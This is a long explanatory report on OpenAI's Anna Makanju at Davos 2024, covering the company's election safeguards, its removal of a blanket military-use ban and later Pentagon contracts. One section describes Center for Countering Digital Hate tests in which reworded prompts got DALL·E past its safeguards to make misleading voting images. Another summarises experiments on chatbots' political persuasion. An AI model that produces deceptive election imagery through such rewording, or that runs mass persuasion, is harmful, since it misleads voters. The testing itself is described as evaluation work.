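# OpenAI's Anna Makanju at Bloomberg House, Davos 2024: Elections and Military Use

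## The conversation at Bloomberg House

On 16 January 2024, Brad Stone of Bloomberg interviewed Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, in Davos, Switzerland. They spoke at Bloomberg House, where the news company held events alongside the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of political and business leaders. The day before, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E, had published a plan to prevent abuse of its tools in that year's elections. Makanju confirmed in the interview that the company was working with the US Defense Department. Less than a week earlier, OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules for customers.

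On the same day, Bloomberg released the conversation as a 39-minute podcast episode, *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anna Makanju Talk AI Expansion, US Politics* (2024). The episode's page has a short description but no transcript, so the account in print depends on the excerpts reporters quoted, which come to several hundred words, most of them Altman's. A newsletter, Ben's Bites' *Key statements from OpenAI at WEF Davos*, lists more of the topics but paraphrases the remarks and doesn't identify who made each one. This report attributes a remark from that list to Makanju only where another source confirms it.

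### Makanju's role and career

Makanju, a lawyer who graduated from Stanford in 2004, had worked on defence policy and election interference before she joined OpenAI. According to Stanford Law School's *Anna Makanju*, she spent five months as an organiser on Barack Obama's first presidential campaign, then joined the Defense Department, where she worked on policy towards the states of the former Yugoslavia and rose to chief of staff for European and NATO policy. She would later discuss OpenAI's work with the department in Davos. Her other government posts included director for Russia at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the White House, adviser at the US mission to the United Nations, and special adviser to Vice President Joe Biden on matters including the war in Ukraine. According to Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju*, she spent eight years in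 the Obama administration.

After the change of administration in 2017, she moved into technology. She worked at SpaceX on access to its satellite internet service, then joined Facebook in 2018. Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Anna Makanju* lists two Facebook posts, public policy manager for global elections and global policy manager for content regulation. Atlantic Council's *Anna Makanju*, a profile from her Facebook years, credits her with leading the company's work on election integrity. She joined OpenAI in 2021 as head of public policy and then became vice president of global affairs, the post she held in Davos. In that job, she traveled around the world with Altman to meet heads of state. She later became vice president of global impact. In April 2026, OpenAI announced her move to its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, to lead work on AI for civil society and philanthropy.

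### Usage policies, and the week before the interview

OpenAI's published usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with its models. A general-purpose model can help with a school essay or a propaganda campaign, and its maker cannot list every use in advance, so the company sets limits and acts against customers who break them. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit in Washington and Brussels, described this approach on Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast, during the same Davos meeting. She said the law should deal with particular harms, such as a faked video made to extort money or manipulate an election, while the company that supplies the model decides which behaviour is suspicious, looks into what the customer is doing, and may cancel the customer's access.

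The podcast's host, Robin Pomeroy, objected that such a system relies heavily on companies' goodwill and that a maverick firm could ignore it. Givens acknowledged the difficulty and proposed that companies be open about how they write their usage policies and whether they enforce them consistently. Governments could then hold a company to a responsible process without dictating what its model may produce.

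On 10 January 2024, OpenAI changed its usage policy and dropped its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses. The news site The Intercept reported the deletion on 12 January. OpenAI published its election plan on 15 January, with measures to identify AI-made images and a reminder that customers could not use its models for political campaigning. Stone spoke with the two executives the next day, four days after The Intercept's report.

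### Altman's dismissal and other subjects

Part of the interview covered neither elections nor military use. Stone asked about the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and reinstate him five days later. According to *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (Pringle, 2024), Altman said the board had held all the power and that he had not thought of returning until some of its members called him the next morning. Makanju interrupted to credit his return to pressure from employees, who believed it was the "right thing". Altman later objected to further questions about what he called "the soap opera". The conversation also covered publishers' lawsuits over training data, payment for artists, and Altman's views on energy and human-level AI.

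### Elections

Nearly all the printed quotations on elections are Altman's. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) quoted him as saying "Elections are a huge deal" and that it was good "that we have a lot of anxiety". The South African site TechCentral carried a second Bloomberg article, by Stone with Isabella Ward, which quoted Altman alongside other executives who spoke in Davos that Tuesday. Earlier that day, Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had pointed out that disinformation and interference were not new to elections. But Altman said, "I don't think this will be the same as before," and added that it is "always a mistake to try to fight the last war".

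Altman described OpenAI as "quite focused" on reducing political misuse of ChatGPT and DALL·E. "Our mind is not at ease," he said. "We're going to have to watch this incredibly closely this year." He worried less about the election's effect on AI, and said both America and AI would "be fine" whatever the result in November. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who was also in Davos, thought social media was a bigger risk to democracy than AI.

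That last question was topical, since Donald Trump had won the Republican caucus in Iowa the night before.

A remark by Makanju on enforcement appears only in a poor source, bizfocushub's *Altman predicts that the US and AI will remain unharmed*, an unsigned rewording of another outlet's report. According to the article, she said that much of the election work came from OpenAI's safety systems team and had been going on for a long time, and that the company had an advantage because it could use its own AI tools to enforce its rules at larger scale. Both points are plausible from someone who had done election policy at Facebook, where the volume of material was a central problem. But the article misdates the coming presidential election to 2020, and it describes Altman as less worried about AI manipulation than in earlier election cycles, which is hard to reconcile with the quotations that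 Stone printed. The wording therefore can't safely be treated as hers, though the substance may be right.

According to the same article, Altman said that OpenAI's tools generate content while social media sites and news publishers distribute it, so the two kinds of company have to work together. If he did, the distinction describes how Makanju's new job differs from her old one. At Facebook, she dealt with a platform that carried political material to voters. OpenAI can refuse to generate such material, but once a customer has copied it elsewhere, the company depends on others to find and remove it.

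### Regulation

In the political part of the interview, Makanju's reliably reported remarks were about regulation. TechCentral reported that she was encouraged by the rules President Biden and the European Union were proposing. She found it remarkable that the American conversation about AI had stayed "very bipartisan". Altman joked, "Both parties hate it." That was consistent with her claim, though two parties can both dislike AI and still fail to agree on a law. Givens, speaking in Davos from outside the industry, similarly said that clear factions had not yet formed and that companies, governments and campaigners were all calling for action.

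Makanju explained her position at greater length in a separate interview with Pomeroy for Radio Davos during the same meeting. The World Economic Forum released it in February 2024 with a speech-recognition transcript, which may contain small errors in wording. She doubted that anyone designing a single regime could foresee how AI would affect every sector. For most purposes she preferred the approach in Biden's executive order on AI, under which each federal agency had to work out safeguards for its own field. For catastrophic risk, however, she wanted a worldwide agreement. Altman's usual model for this was the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites.

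Makanju said such an agency might specify the safeguards a model needs to prevent particular harms. Countries that adopted them would receive something in return, perhaps access to computing power or models tailored to their needs. Pomeroy objected that nuclear power has a clear purpose and well-understood accidents, while the catastrophic risks of AI were still undefined. Makanju agreed that the discussion had been "fairly theoretical" and said an OpenAI team was trying to make the risks more specific. She answered the worry that governments were too divided to agree by saying that the Cold War powers had managed to set up nuclear inspections because each saw them as being in its own interest.

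Makanju said large AI companies should meet some legal requirements, while small firms should be exempt. Training a next-generation model took tens if not hundreds of millions of dollars, she said, and a company that could spend that much could afford to comply. She was aware of the suspicion that large AI companies ask for rules to shut out rivals, but complained that a company which opposed regulation was accused of dodging responsibility. OpenAI had recently formed the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft, Google and Anthropic to agree on common safety practices. Makanju presented the group as a source of technical knowledge for regulators, and said she did not think "anyone should trust companies to self-regulate".

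On Radio Davos, Makanju admired the fact that so many countries had agreed on the EU's AI Act, a complex and controversial law, but said that OpenAI still did not know its details. Asked what to watch for in 2024, she said that the United States might or might not legislate and that "attention is really shifting now to elections". She did not elaborate, and may have meant that the debate about AI would turn to elections, or that politicians would be too busy campaigning to pass laws.

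### Military work

On the military, by contrast, Makanju made almost all the reported remarks. She presented the 10 January change as part of a broader update that adjusted the usage policy to new uses of ChatGPT and OpenAI's other tools. She said the old policy had contained "what was essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and that many people, whom she did not identify, had thought it ruled out uses "very much aligned with what we want to see in the world". By her account, the deletion cleared up a misunderstanding about which work was acceptable.

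She named two projects. "We've been doing work with the Department of Defense on cybersecurity tools," she said, as quoted by Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military community. She specified that the tools were for open-source software that protects critical infrastructure. Bloomberg tied this work to the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research-funding agency. The other project concerned suicide among veterans. Stars and Stripes wrote that OpenAI had "teamed up" with the Defense Department on it, while Bloomberg described only initial talks with the US government. Makanju said OpenAI had "been exploring whether it can assist", which fits Bloomberg's version better. She gave no further details of either project.

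OpenAI announced its part in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023, when the blanket ban was still in force, so the company evidently did not read the ban as forbidding all work with a Pentagon agency. This supports Makanju's claim that the wording was a poor guide to what OpenAI would accept. It also means that the DARPA collaboration did not depend on the ban's deletion. The new wording mattered more for work that OpenAI had not yet taken on.

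Makanju said customers still could not use OpenAI's technology to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people. These rules prohibit particular uses of a model, while the blanket ban had excluded all military work, whatever its purpose.

Makanju was also asked whether the US government had requested that OpenAI restrict its cooperation with foreign militaries. She said no, and added that the company was currently focused on American security agencies. She did not say that OpenAI was ready to work with other countries' armed forces, or that it had refused to.

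She explained the American focus by saying that OpenAI had always believed "democracies need to be in the lead on this technology". But on Radio Davos she wanted a regime for catastrophic risk "that includes every country", and described China as an active regulator at home and an engaged participant in the United Nations talks on AI. The two aims are compatible if democracies build the most capable systems and every country accepts the same limits on the most dangerous ones, but they conflict if rival governments see military work by a leading American company as a reason to stay out of the agreement.

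## How OpenAI's election safeguards worked

OpenAI's election plan of 15 January 2024 was more specific than the remarks on stage in Davos. The company would refuse some requests for images, forbid certain political uses of its models, direct voters to official information, and help others identify images made with DALL·E. Staff from its safety, threat intelligence, legal, engineering and policy teams shared the work.

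### Refusing images of candidates

DALL·E declined requests for images of real people, including candidates. This only works if the software recognises what the user is asking for. A user can describe a politician without naming them, or ask for a misleading scene with no politician in it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns against online disinformation, tried both tactics. Its researchers wrote 40 prompts about the coming US election, half on Trump or Biden in compromising situations and half on election fraud or voter intimidation. They ran the prompts on four image generators, including DALL·E in the paid ChatGPT Plus, first in plain language and then reworded to get past the safeguards. A run counted as a safeguard failure if at least two of three researchers found the image realistic and at least two thought it could mislead.

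ChatGPT Plus blocked every candidate image but produced misleading images about voting in 11 of 20 runs (55%), so its software was evidently far better at recognising politicians than staged scenes of fraud. Its overall failure rate of 28% was the lowest of the four tools, and Midjourney's 65% was the highest. ChatGPT Plus produced no realistic images from the plainly worded prompts. All its failures came from reworded ones, so a casual user would have produced misleading images less often than the 55% suggests. According to the Center, OpenAI already prohibited pictures of ballot boxes and protests that might influence politics.

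### Campaign tools, impersonation and voter deterrence

OpenAI's usage policy barred customers from building applications for political campaigning or lobbying. It also barred chatbots that pose as real people, such as candidates, or as institutions, such as local governments. The policy banned applications that deter people from voting, for example by giving the wrong polling date or arguing that a vote is meaningless.

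Such rules work only if OpenAI finds the customers who break them. In slides from May 2024, OpenAI described automated monitoring of its services and a way for users to report GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that people build and share.

OpenAI took its first known action against a political campaign tool on 19 January 2024, three days after the Davos interview. Spectrum News (2024) reported that it had suspended Delphi, a start-up whose voice bot imitated Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. Visitors to the website Dean.Bot could talk with the bot in real time. Delphi had built it for We Deserve Better, a super PAC (a group that can raise unlimited money to support a candidate as long as it stays independent of the campaign). The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman had given the group $1 million, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends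 bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips*. Matt Krisiloff, one of the group's two founders, was Altman's former chief of staff.

After The Washington Post asked about OpenAI's rules, Krisiloff told Delphi to take ChatGPT out of the bot and use open-source technology instead. Late that Friday, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account and Delphi switched off the bot. OpenAI said the developer had been "knowingly violating" its rules on campaigning and impersonation. Delphi said it had mistakenly believed the bot was acceptable, apologised, and banned political organisations from its own platform. The website had labelled the bot as an AI tool, but OpenAI's ban on campaigning had no exception for labelled bots.

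OpenAI was evidently willing to enforce the ban, even on a project with a founder close to its chief executive. It is less clear whether OpenAI could find violations by itself, since the suspension followed a newspaper article. Krisiloff's request also showed that a usage policy lets a company cut off a customer but can't stop that customer from rebuilding the same product with another company's model.

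### Directing voters to official sources

When American users asked about voting procedure, such as where to vote, ChatGPT directed them to CanIVote.org, a website of the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members oversee elections in most states. In May 2024, OpenAI began directing users with similar questions about that year's European election to the European Parliament's website. From 5 November, Americans who asked about results saw a message encouraging them to check the Associated Press, Reuters or their election board.

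A language model can give an outdated deadline or invent a rule, and a referral lets voters check with the officials responsible. But ChatGPT gave the link only for "certain" questions, and it could give an ordinary answer to a question it didn't recognise as procedural. Users could also ignore the link.

### C2PA credentials

OpenAI attached C2PA credentials to images from DALL·E 3. When the model produces an image, OpenAI's software writes a record of how the image was made, including the tool used and any later actions, such as a change of file format. The software adds a hash of the image data to the record, which is a short string of characters that changes if the data changes. It then signs the record with OpenAI's private key. The image file contains the record, the signature, and a certificate that links OpenAI to the matching public key.

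Anyone with suitable software can check a picture and its record. The program recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the record, which exposes changes to the picture. It then uses the public key to verify the signature, which exposes changes to the record, and confirms that a trusted authority issued the certificate. A forger would need OpenAI's private key to pass off a false record as the company's. This supports the claim in OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that people "cannot easily fake or alter" the information. When a user edits a picture in ChatGPT, the software adds the edit to the record. In OpenAI's example, the edit added a Santa hat to a picture of a caterpillar.

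The signature doesn't stop someone from removing the credential to pass off a DALL·E image as a photograph. The credential is stored in the file alongside the pixels, and the picture looks the same without it. A screenshot copies only the visible picture into a new file, and a website that compresses uploads may also discard the credential. A checking program then finds an unsigned image, like countless ordinary photographs, with no broken signature to flag. A valid credential is therefore strong evidence of an image's origin, but a missing one shows very little.

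A watermark is a faint signal in the image or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot. But it carries less information than a credential, and a detector may occasionally find a watermark where none exists. In 2024, OpenAI watermarked the output of Voice Engine, a voice model in limited testing, while relying on C2PA credentials for DALL·E.

OpenAI had developed a text watermark that withstood paraphrasing but failed when someone translated the text or had another model reword it. The company also worried that the watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. In August 2024 OpenAI was still considering whether to release it, so the provenance measures could not identify a propaganda article written with ChatGPT.

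### The provenance classifier

The provenance classifier estimates how likely it is that DALL·E 3 produced an image, without needing a credential. In May 2024, OpenAI invited a first group of testers, including research laboratories and journalism nonprofits, to apply for access. In the company's internal tests, an early version identified about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.5% of non-AI images. Compression, cropping and saturation changes had little effect, but other modifications reduced its accuracy. It also flagged about 5–10% of images from other companies' AI models.

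The classifier's flags would be less reliable in practice than these rates suggest, because DALL·E images are a small minority of what a newsroom or social media site has to check. Suppose someone runs 100,000 images through the classifier, of which DALL·E made 1,000 and the rest are ordinary photographs. The classifier would flag 980 of the DALL·E images and, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, 495 of the photographs. About a third of its 1,475 flags would therefore be wrong.

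The classifier's flags are less reliable if the collection includes other AI images. If 10,000 of the 99,000 came from other generators, the classifier would flag 500 to 1,000 of them, plus 445 of the remaining photographs. Only 40–51% of the flagged images would then be from DALL·E. A flag gives an editor a reason to investigate an image, but it isn't enough to justify a public accusation. Even a correct flag doesn't show whether the image is deceptive, and the classifier usually won't flag a fake from another generator.

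### Makanju's letter to Senator Warner

On 29 May 2024, Makanju described many of these measures in a letter to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. Warner had written to OpenAI two weeks earlier about the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, an agreement among technology companies. Makanju (2024) wrote that all methods of tracing content "have strengths and limitations" and that credentials depended on wide adoption across platforms. She acknowledged that some modifications weakened the classifier and that it was less reliable at telling DALL·E images from those of other AI models. She did not include the published rates.

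Makanju also reported contact with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps protect election systems, and meetings with officials in Europe, India, South Korea and Mexico. OpenAI and Microsoft were paying for public education about AI-made media through a fund whose recipients included a training programme for older Americans. The letter describes OpenAI's methods fairly well, but not their results. Makanju didn't say how many accounts OpenAI had suspended or how many image requests it had refused, and she didn't mention the Dean Phillips bot or the ban on campaign applications.

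### The figures of November 2024

On 8 November 2024, three days after the presidential election, OpenAI reported that about 1 million ChatGPT responses had directed people to CanIVote.org in the month before the vote. On election day and the day after, about 2 million responses had encouraged people who asked for results to check news sources. The company also estimated that in the month before election day, ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Biden and Tim Walz.

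The figures show that the safeguards were in regular use. They count responses and requests rather than people, so one persistent user could account for many refusals. OpenAI didn't say how many procedural questions went without a referral or how many forbidden images the safeguards failed to block, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The figures also don't show how many people followed the links, or whether users intended the refused images as deception or as jokes.

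Establishing an effect on voters would be even harder, because it would require comparing similar people who did and didn't encounter a safeguard. OpenAI could have randomly varied the wording of its referrals and measured how many users followed each version, but that would not have shown whether anyone voted who otherwise wouldn't have.

OpenAI also looked for influence operations among its users and published reports in May, August and October 2024 on those it had disrupted. In November, it said it had seen no evidence that operations aimed at the US election had used its models to go viral or build lasting audiences. This finding is more useful than a count of closed accounts because it concerns reach, but it covers only the operations that OpenAI detected.

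### How persuasive the models are

OpenAI said it banned applications for political campaigning because it was "still working to understand how effective our tools might be for personalized persuasion". Researchers have since answered much of that question with controlled experiments.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment on the 2024 presidential race in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Harris or Trump. The conversations moved support towards the model's candidate by about 2–3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, which doesn't mean that 2–3% of voters changed their vote. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, and it was strongest among people who had initially opposed that candidate. In Massachusetts, the effect exceeded 10 points on a ballot measure to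 legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because voters have weaker opinions about an unfamiliar measure than about Trump.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

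The two studies differ on whether conversation makes a model more persuasive. In the British experiments, talking with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. But this instruction also made some of them less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this prompt, compared with 78% with others.

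Other experiments compared AI with the methods campaigns already use. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. In the first, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30–60 second campaign video. The conversations probably took longer than the video, so the extra time may explain some of the gap.

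*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by having both people and AI models argue by text. On British policy issues, AI shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Much of AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information it provides rather than from better rhetoric.

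*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults in which models urged people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral conversation, this raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. None of these experiments measured votes. Participants were also paid to take part, whereas a voter can close the chat and will hear from the other side.

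On this evidence, OpenAI's caution about campaign chatbots was reasonable, though personalisation, the risk it named, appears to matter less than a model's ability to argue at length with many facts. But the ban has limited reach, because a campaign could run a small open model without OpenAI's permission. In the 2025 British study, Hackenburg and colleagues raised such a model's persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 points, level with a version of GPT-4o, by scoring its possible replies and choosing the best.

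### The rules for the 2026 midterms

For the US midterm elections of November 2026, OpenAI replaced its broad language about campaign applications with a more specific rule. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), customers could not use its products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns could use them for human-directed work, such as internal briefings, everyday writing, translation and administration. OpenAI also refused political advertising on its platform. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, pointed out that OpenAI's formal usage policy still banned "any use for" political campaigning. OpenAI said the policy allowed human-directed work, but a campaign that read only the formal wording could reasonably have concluded that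 such work was banned.

The distinction mattered because campaigns had begun using AI to contact voters directly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described chatbots that could hold thousands of text conversations a day, recording voters' concerns and sometimes trying to change their minds. A campaign that used OpenAI's models to argue for its candidate this way would break the 2026 rule.

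OpenAI changed its other safeguards too. ChatGPT used information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information with election officials, and showed live vote counts from the Associated Press. For images, the company added Google's SynthID watermark alongside C2PA credentials and previewed a public tool that checks for both. By October, requests for scenes of election interference produced cartoon-like pictures instead of realistic ones, in response to the kind of weakness the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found in 2024. OpenAI also backed a Senate bill, which it had first endorsed in May 2024, to prohibit knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made media about federal candidates. Bernard noted that the bill appeared to place no burden on the companies whose models make such media.

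Rules for campaigns don't cover a voter who asks ChatGPT for advice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described a West Virginia man who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It declined to tell him how to vote but compared the candidates by criteria he chose. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, warned that a chatbot might select facts that reinforce a user's leaning. As a safeguard in these conversations, OpenAI trains and tests its models for political neutrality. The day before the election, McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

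## What the military ban covered and what replaced it

The usage policy that barred campaign chatbots also contained OpenAI's rule on military work. The company rewrote that rule five days before it published its election plan. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) quoted both versions.

| | Until 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
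| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Don't "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | No "weapons development" | Don't "develop or use weapons" |
| Military work | No "military and warfare" | No mention |

The new rule banned specific acts rather than military use as a whole, so it applied to a civilian designing a rifle as much as to an army. It also forbade destroying property and breaching the security of a computer system without authorisation. Armed forces could now use the models for anything the rule did not forbid.

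The word "military" in the blanket ban was ambiguous. It could describe the customer, which would rule out all work for the Defense Department, or the activity, which would rule out only work with a high risk of physical harm, as the general rule above it suggested. An OpenAI spokesperson told Army Technology, a trade publication, that it had been unclear whether the old text allowed useful work such as the DARPA collaboration.

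According to TechRadar, OpenAI employees disclosed that the Pentagon had used the company's models through Microsoft while the ban was in force. Microsoft had a licence to the technology and sold access under its own policies. In 2023, OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

### Three test cases

The old rule left unclear whether repairing open-source code for DARPA was allowed, because the work was for a military agency but carried little risk of physical harm. The new rule allows it. Finding a flaw often means showing that an attack would succeed, but doing this on a private copy of the software breaches nobody's security.

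Processing a military purchase order was also doubtful under the old rule, for the same reason. The new rule clearly allows an order for office chairs. An order for artillery shells was less clear, because the 2024 text covered developing and using weapons but not buying them. OpenAI closed this gap in October 2025 by adding "procurement" to the weapons clause. It is still unclear whether the clause covers fuel for a tank or spare parts for a bomber, which are not weapons but keep weapons working.

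The third case is an intelligence summary that officers later use to choose targets. The old rule prohibited this on almost any reading. The new rule is less clear, because the analyst who asks for the summary doesn't fire a weapon or injure anyone but may help someone else do both. The 2024 text didn't specify how directly a use had to contribute to killing before it counted as harm. The case was realistic even then, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supports American combat operations, had publicly speculated about using ChatGPT to help its analysts.

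### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor of the anthropology of technology at Lancaster University, raised this third kind of case. She told The Intercept that the new wording left OpenAI free to support military operations as long as it did not help develop a weapon, narrowly defined. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to a warfighting platform while claiming no involvement in weapons, because a weapon depends on the command system around it.

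OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the bans on weapons, injury and destruction covered any use of its technology, "including by the military". His statement addresses a suspicion that armed forces were exempt, but not Suchman's objection, which was about work those bans don't cover. Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that identified military use as a risk. She argued that the new policy replaced a safety standard with "flexibility and compliance with the law", although much of warfare is lawful. She also warned that language models' biases and invented facts would lead to less precise military operations and more civilian deaths. Felix's assurance helps only if the model's output is part of a forbidden act,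 so a wrong intelligence summary could get people killed without anyone breaking the rule.

Felix also replied that OpenAI wanted to pursue national security work that fitted its mission, such as work on DARPA's cybersecurity tools, and that the new policy allowed "the ability to have these discussions". This is a fair reason to amend the old text but a weak one for deleting it, because an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have removed the doubt about such work and left the rest of the ban in place.

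Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected to the timing, given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza. She found the new language vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it. Felix said that a principle such as "Don't harm others" was "broad yet easily grasped" and that weapons and injury were clear examples. Those examples are clear, but they don't cover the purchase order or the intelligence summary, and he did not explain how OpenAI would detect a violation by a military customer.

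### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's competition, OpenAI's main example of useful military work, ran from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe it as the largest competition so far for "cyber reasoning systems", programs that find and repair security flaws autonomously. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software. Each team's system had to find a flaw, prove it existed (usually with an input that triggered it), and write a patch.

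The rules banned human help during the scored rounds, as Trail of Bits (2025) explained after its team came second. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), an account of the winning system, competitors had fixed budgets for computing and language models. Their systems could use the internet only to reach approved commercial models and the resources needed to build the system.

Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems searched 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

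Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits, where Khlaaf worked when she criticised the new policy, won $3 million, and the security company Theori won $1.5 million.

OpenAI's role was to supply the competitors, and for the final it gave them technical support and $350,000 in credits for its models, or $50,000 per team. Anthropic and Google gave the same amounts. Makanju's remark about "doing work" on cybersecurity tools was therefore accurate, though a listener could have imagined a larger role. The finalists had to release their systems as open-source software, so a hospital or power company can use them for free, but an attacker can also use them to look for unrepaired flaws.

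### Suicide among veterans

Makanju's other example, talks about preventing suicide among veterans, does not appear to have led to an announced project. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (February 2026) listed the company's existing Pentagon work as the DARPA collaboration and a pilot with the department's AI office, and did not mention veterans. Such a project might not appear in a list of Pentagon work, though, because a separate department, Veterans Affairs, runs the government's health services for veterans.

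The old ban would have been a weak obstacle to this project. Veterans are civilians, and preventing suicide is not warfare.

### From drone defence to "warfighting"

OpenAI's later military work was much closer to combat than either of Makanju's examples. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American maker of drones and other weapons, to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. OpenAI presented the work as defensive, but the limits Makanju gave in Davos had no exception for defence, and shooting down a drone destroys property, usually with a weapon.

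In April 2025, at a Vanderbilt University conference on modern conflict, Altman declined to rule out ever helping to develop weapons, though he did not expect to do so in the foreseeable future. He was talking about what OpenAI itself might do, whereas Makanju had described a rule for customers. A usage policy doesn't restrict OpenAI, because the company can rewrite it or agree to separate terms.

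Two months later, OpenAI accepted a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI Signs $200M Defense Department Deal*, reported that OpenAI had also grouped its public-sector products under the name OpenAI for Government. The contract's record on HigherGov, a database of government contracts, describes prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Warfighting goes well beyond repairing open-source code, while enterprise covers office work such as the purchase order.

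The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gave more detail, based on over 400 pages of records that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI had signed similar contracts in 2025. The four companies agreed to share expertise with the department, join simulated exercises and help refine models for uses including intelligence analysis and "autonomous systems".

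The contracts also asked the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called this a conflict of interest and argued for independent assessment. Her objection is strongest for risks that would cost a company sales, such as unreliability in combat, because the company has a reason to understate them.

In October 2025, OpenAI changed its public rules again. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval" and automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review. An outsider could no longer tell from the policy alone whether the intelligence summary was allowed, because that depended on whether OpenAI had approved the customer.

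### The classified-network agreement

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Defense Department's classified networks. Anthropic had refused a similar deal unless the contract banned domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred the government from using its services. A federal judge overturned the decision in August.

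OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the government's newer name for the Defense Department, set out three "red lines". The department could not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions.

The contract wording that OpenAI published is narrower. It allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", which is close to the standard Khlaaf had warned about two years earlier. It forbids the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The contract also refers to a Pentagon directive that requires testing before anyone deploys AI in autonomous systems, so it anticipates such systems.

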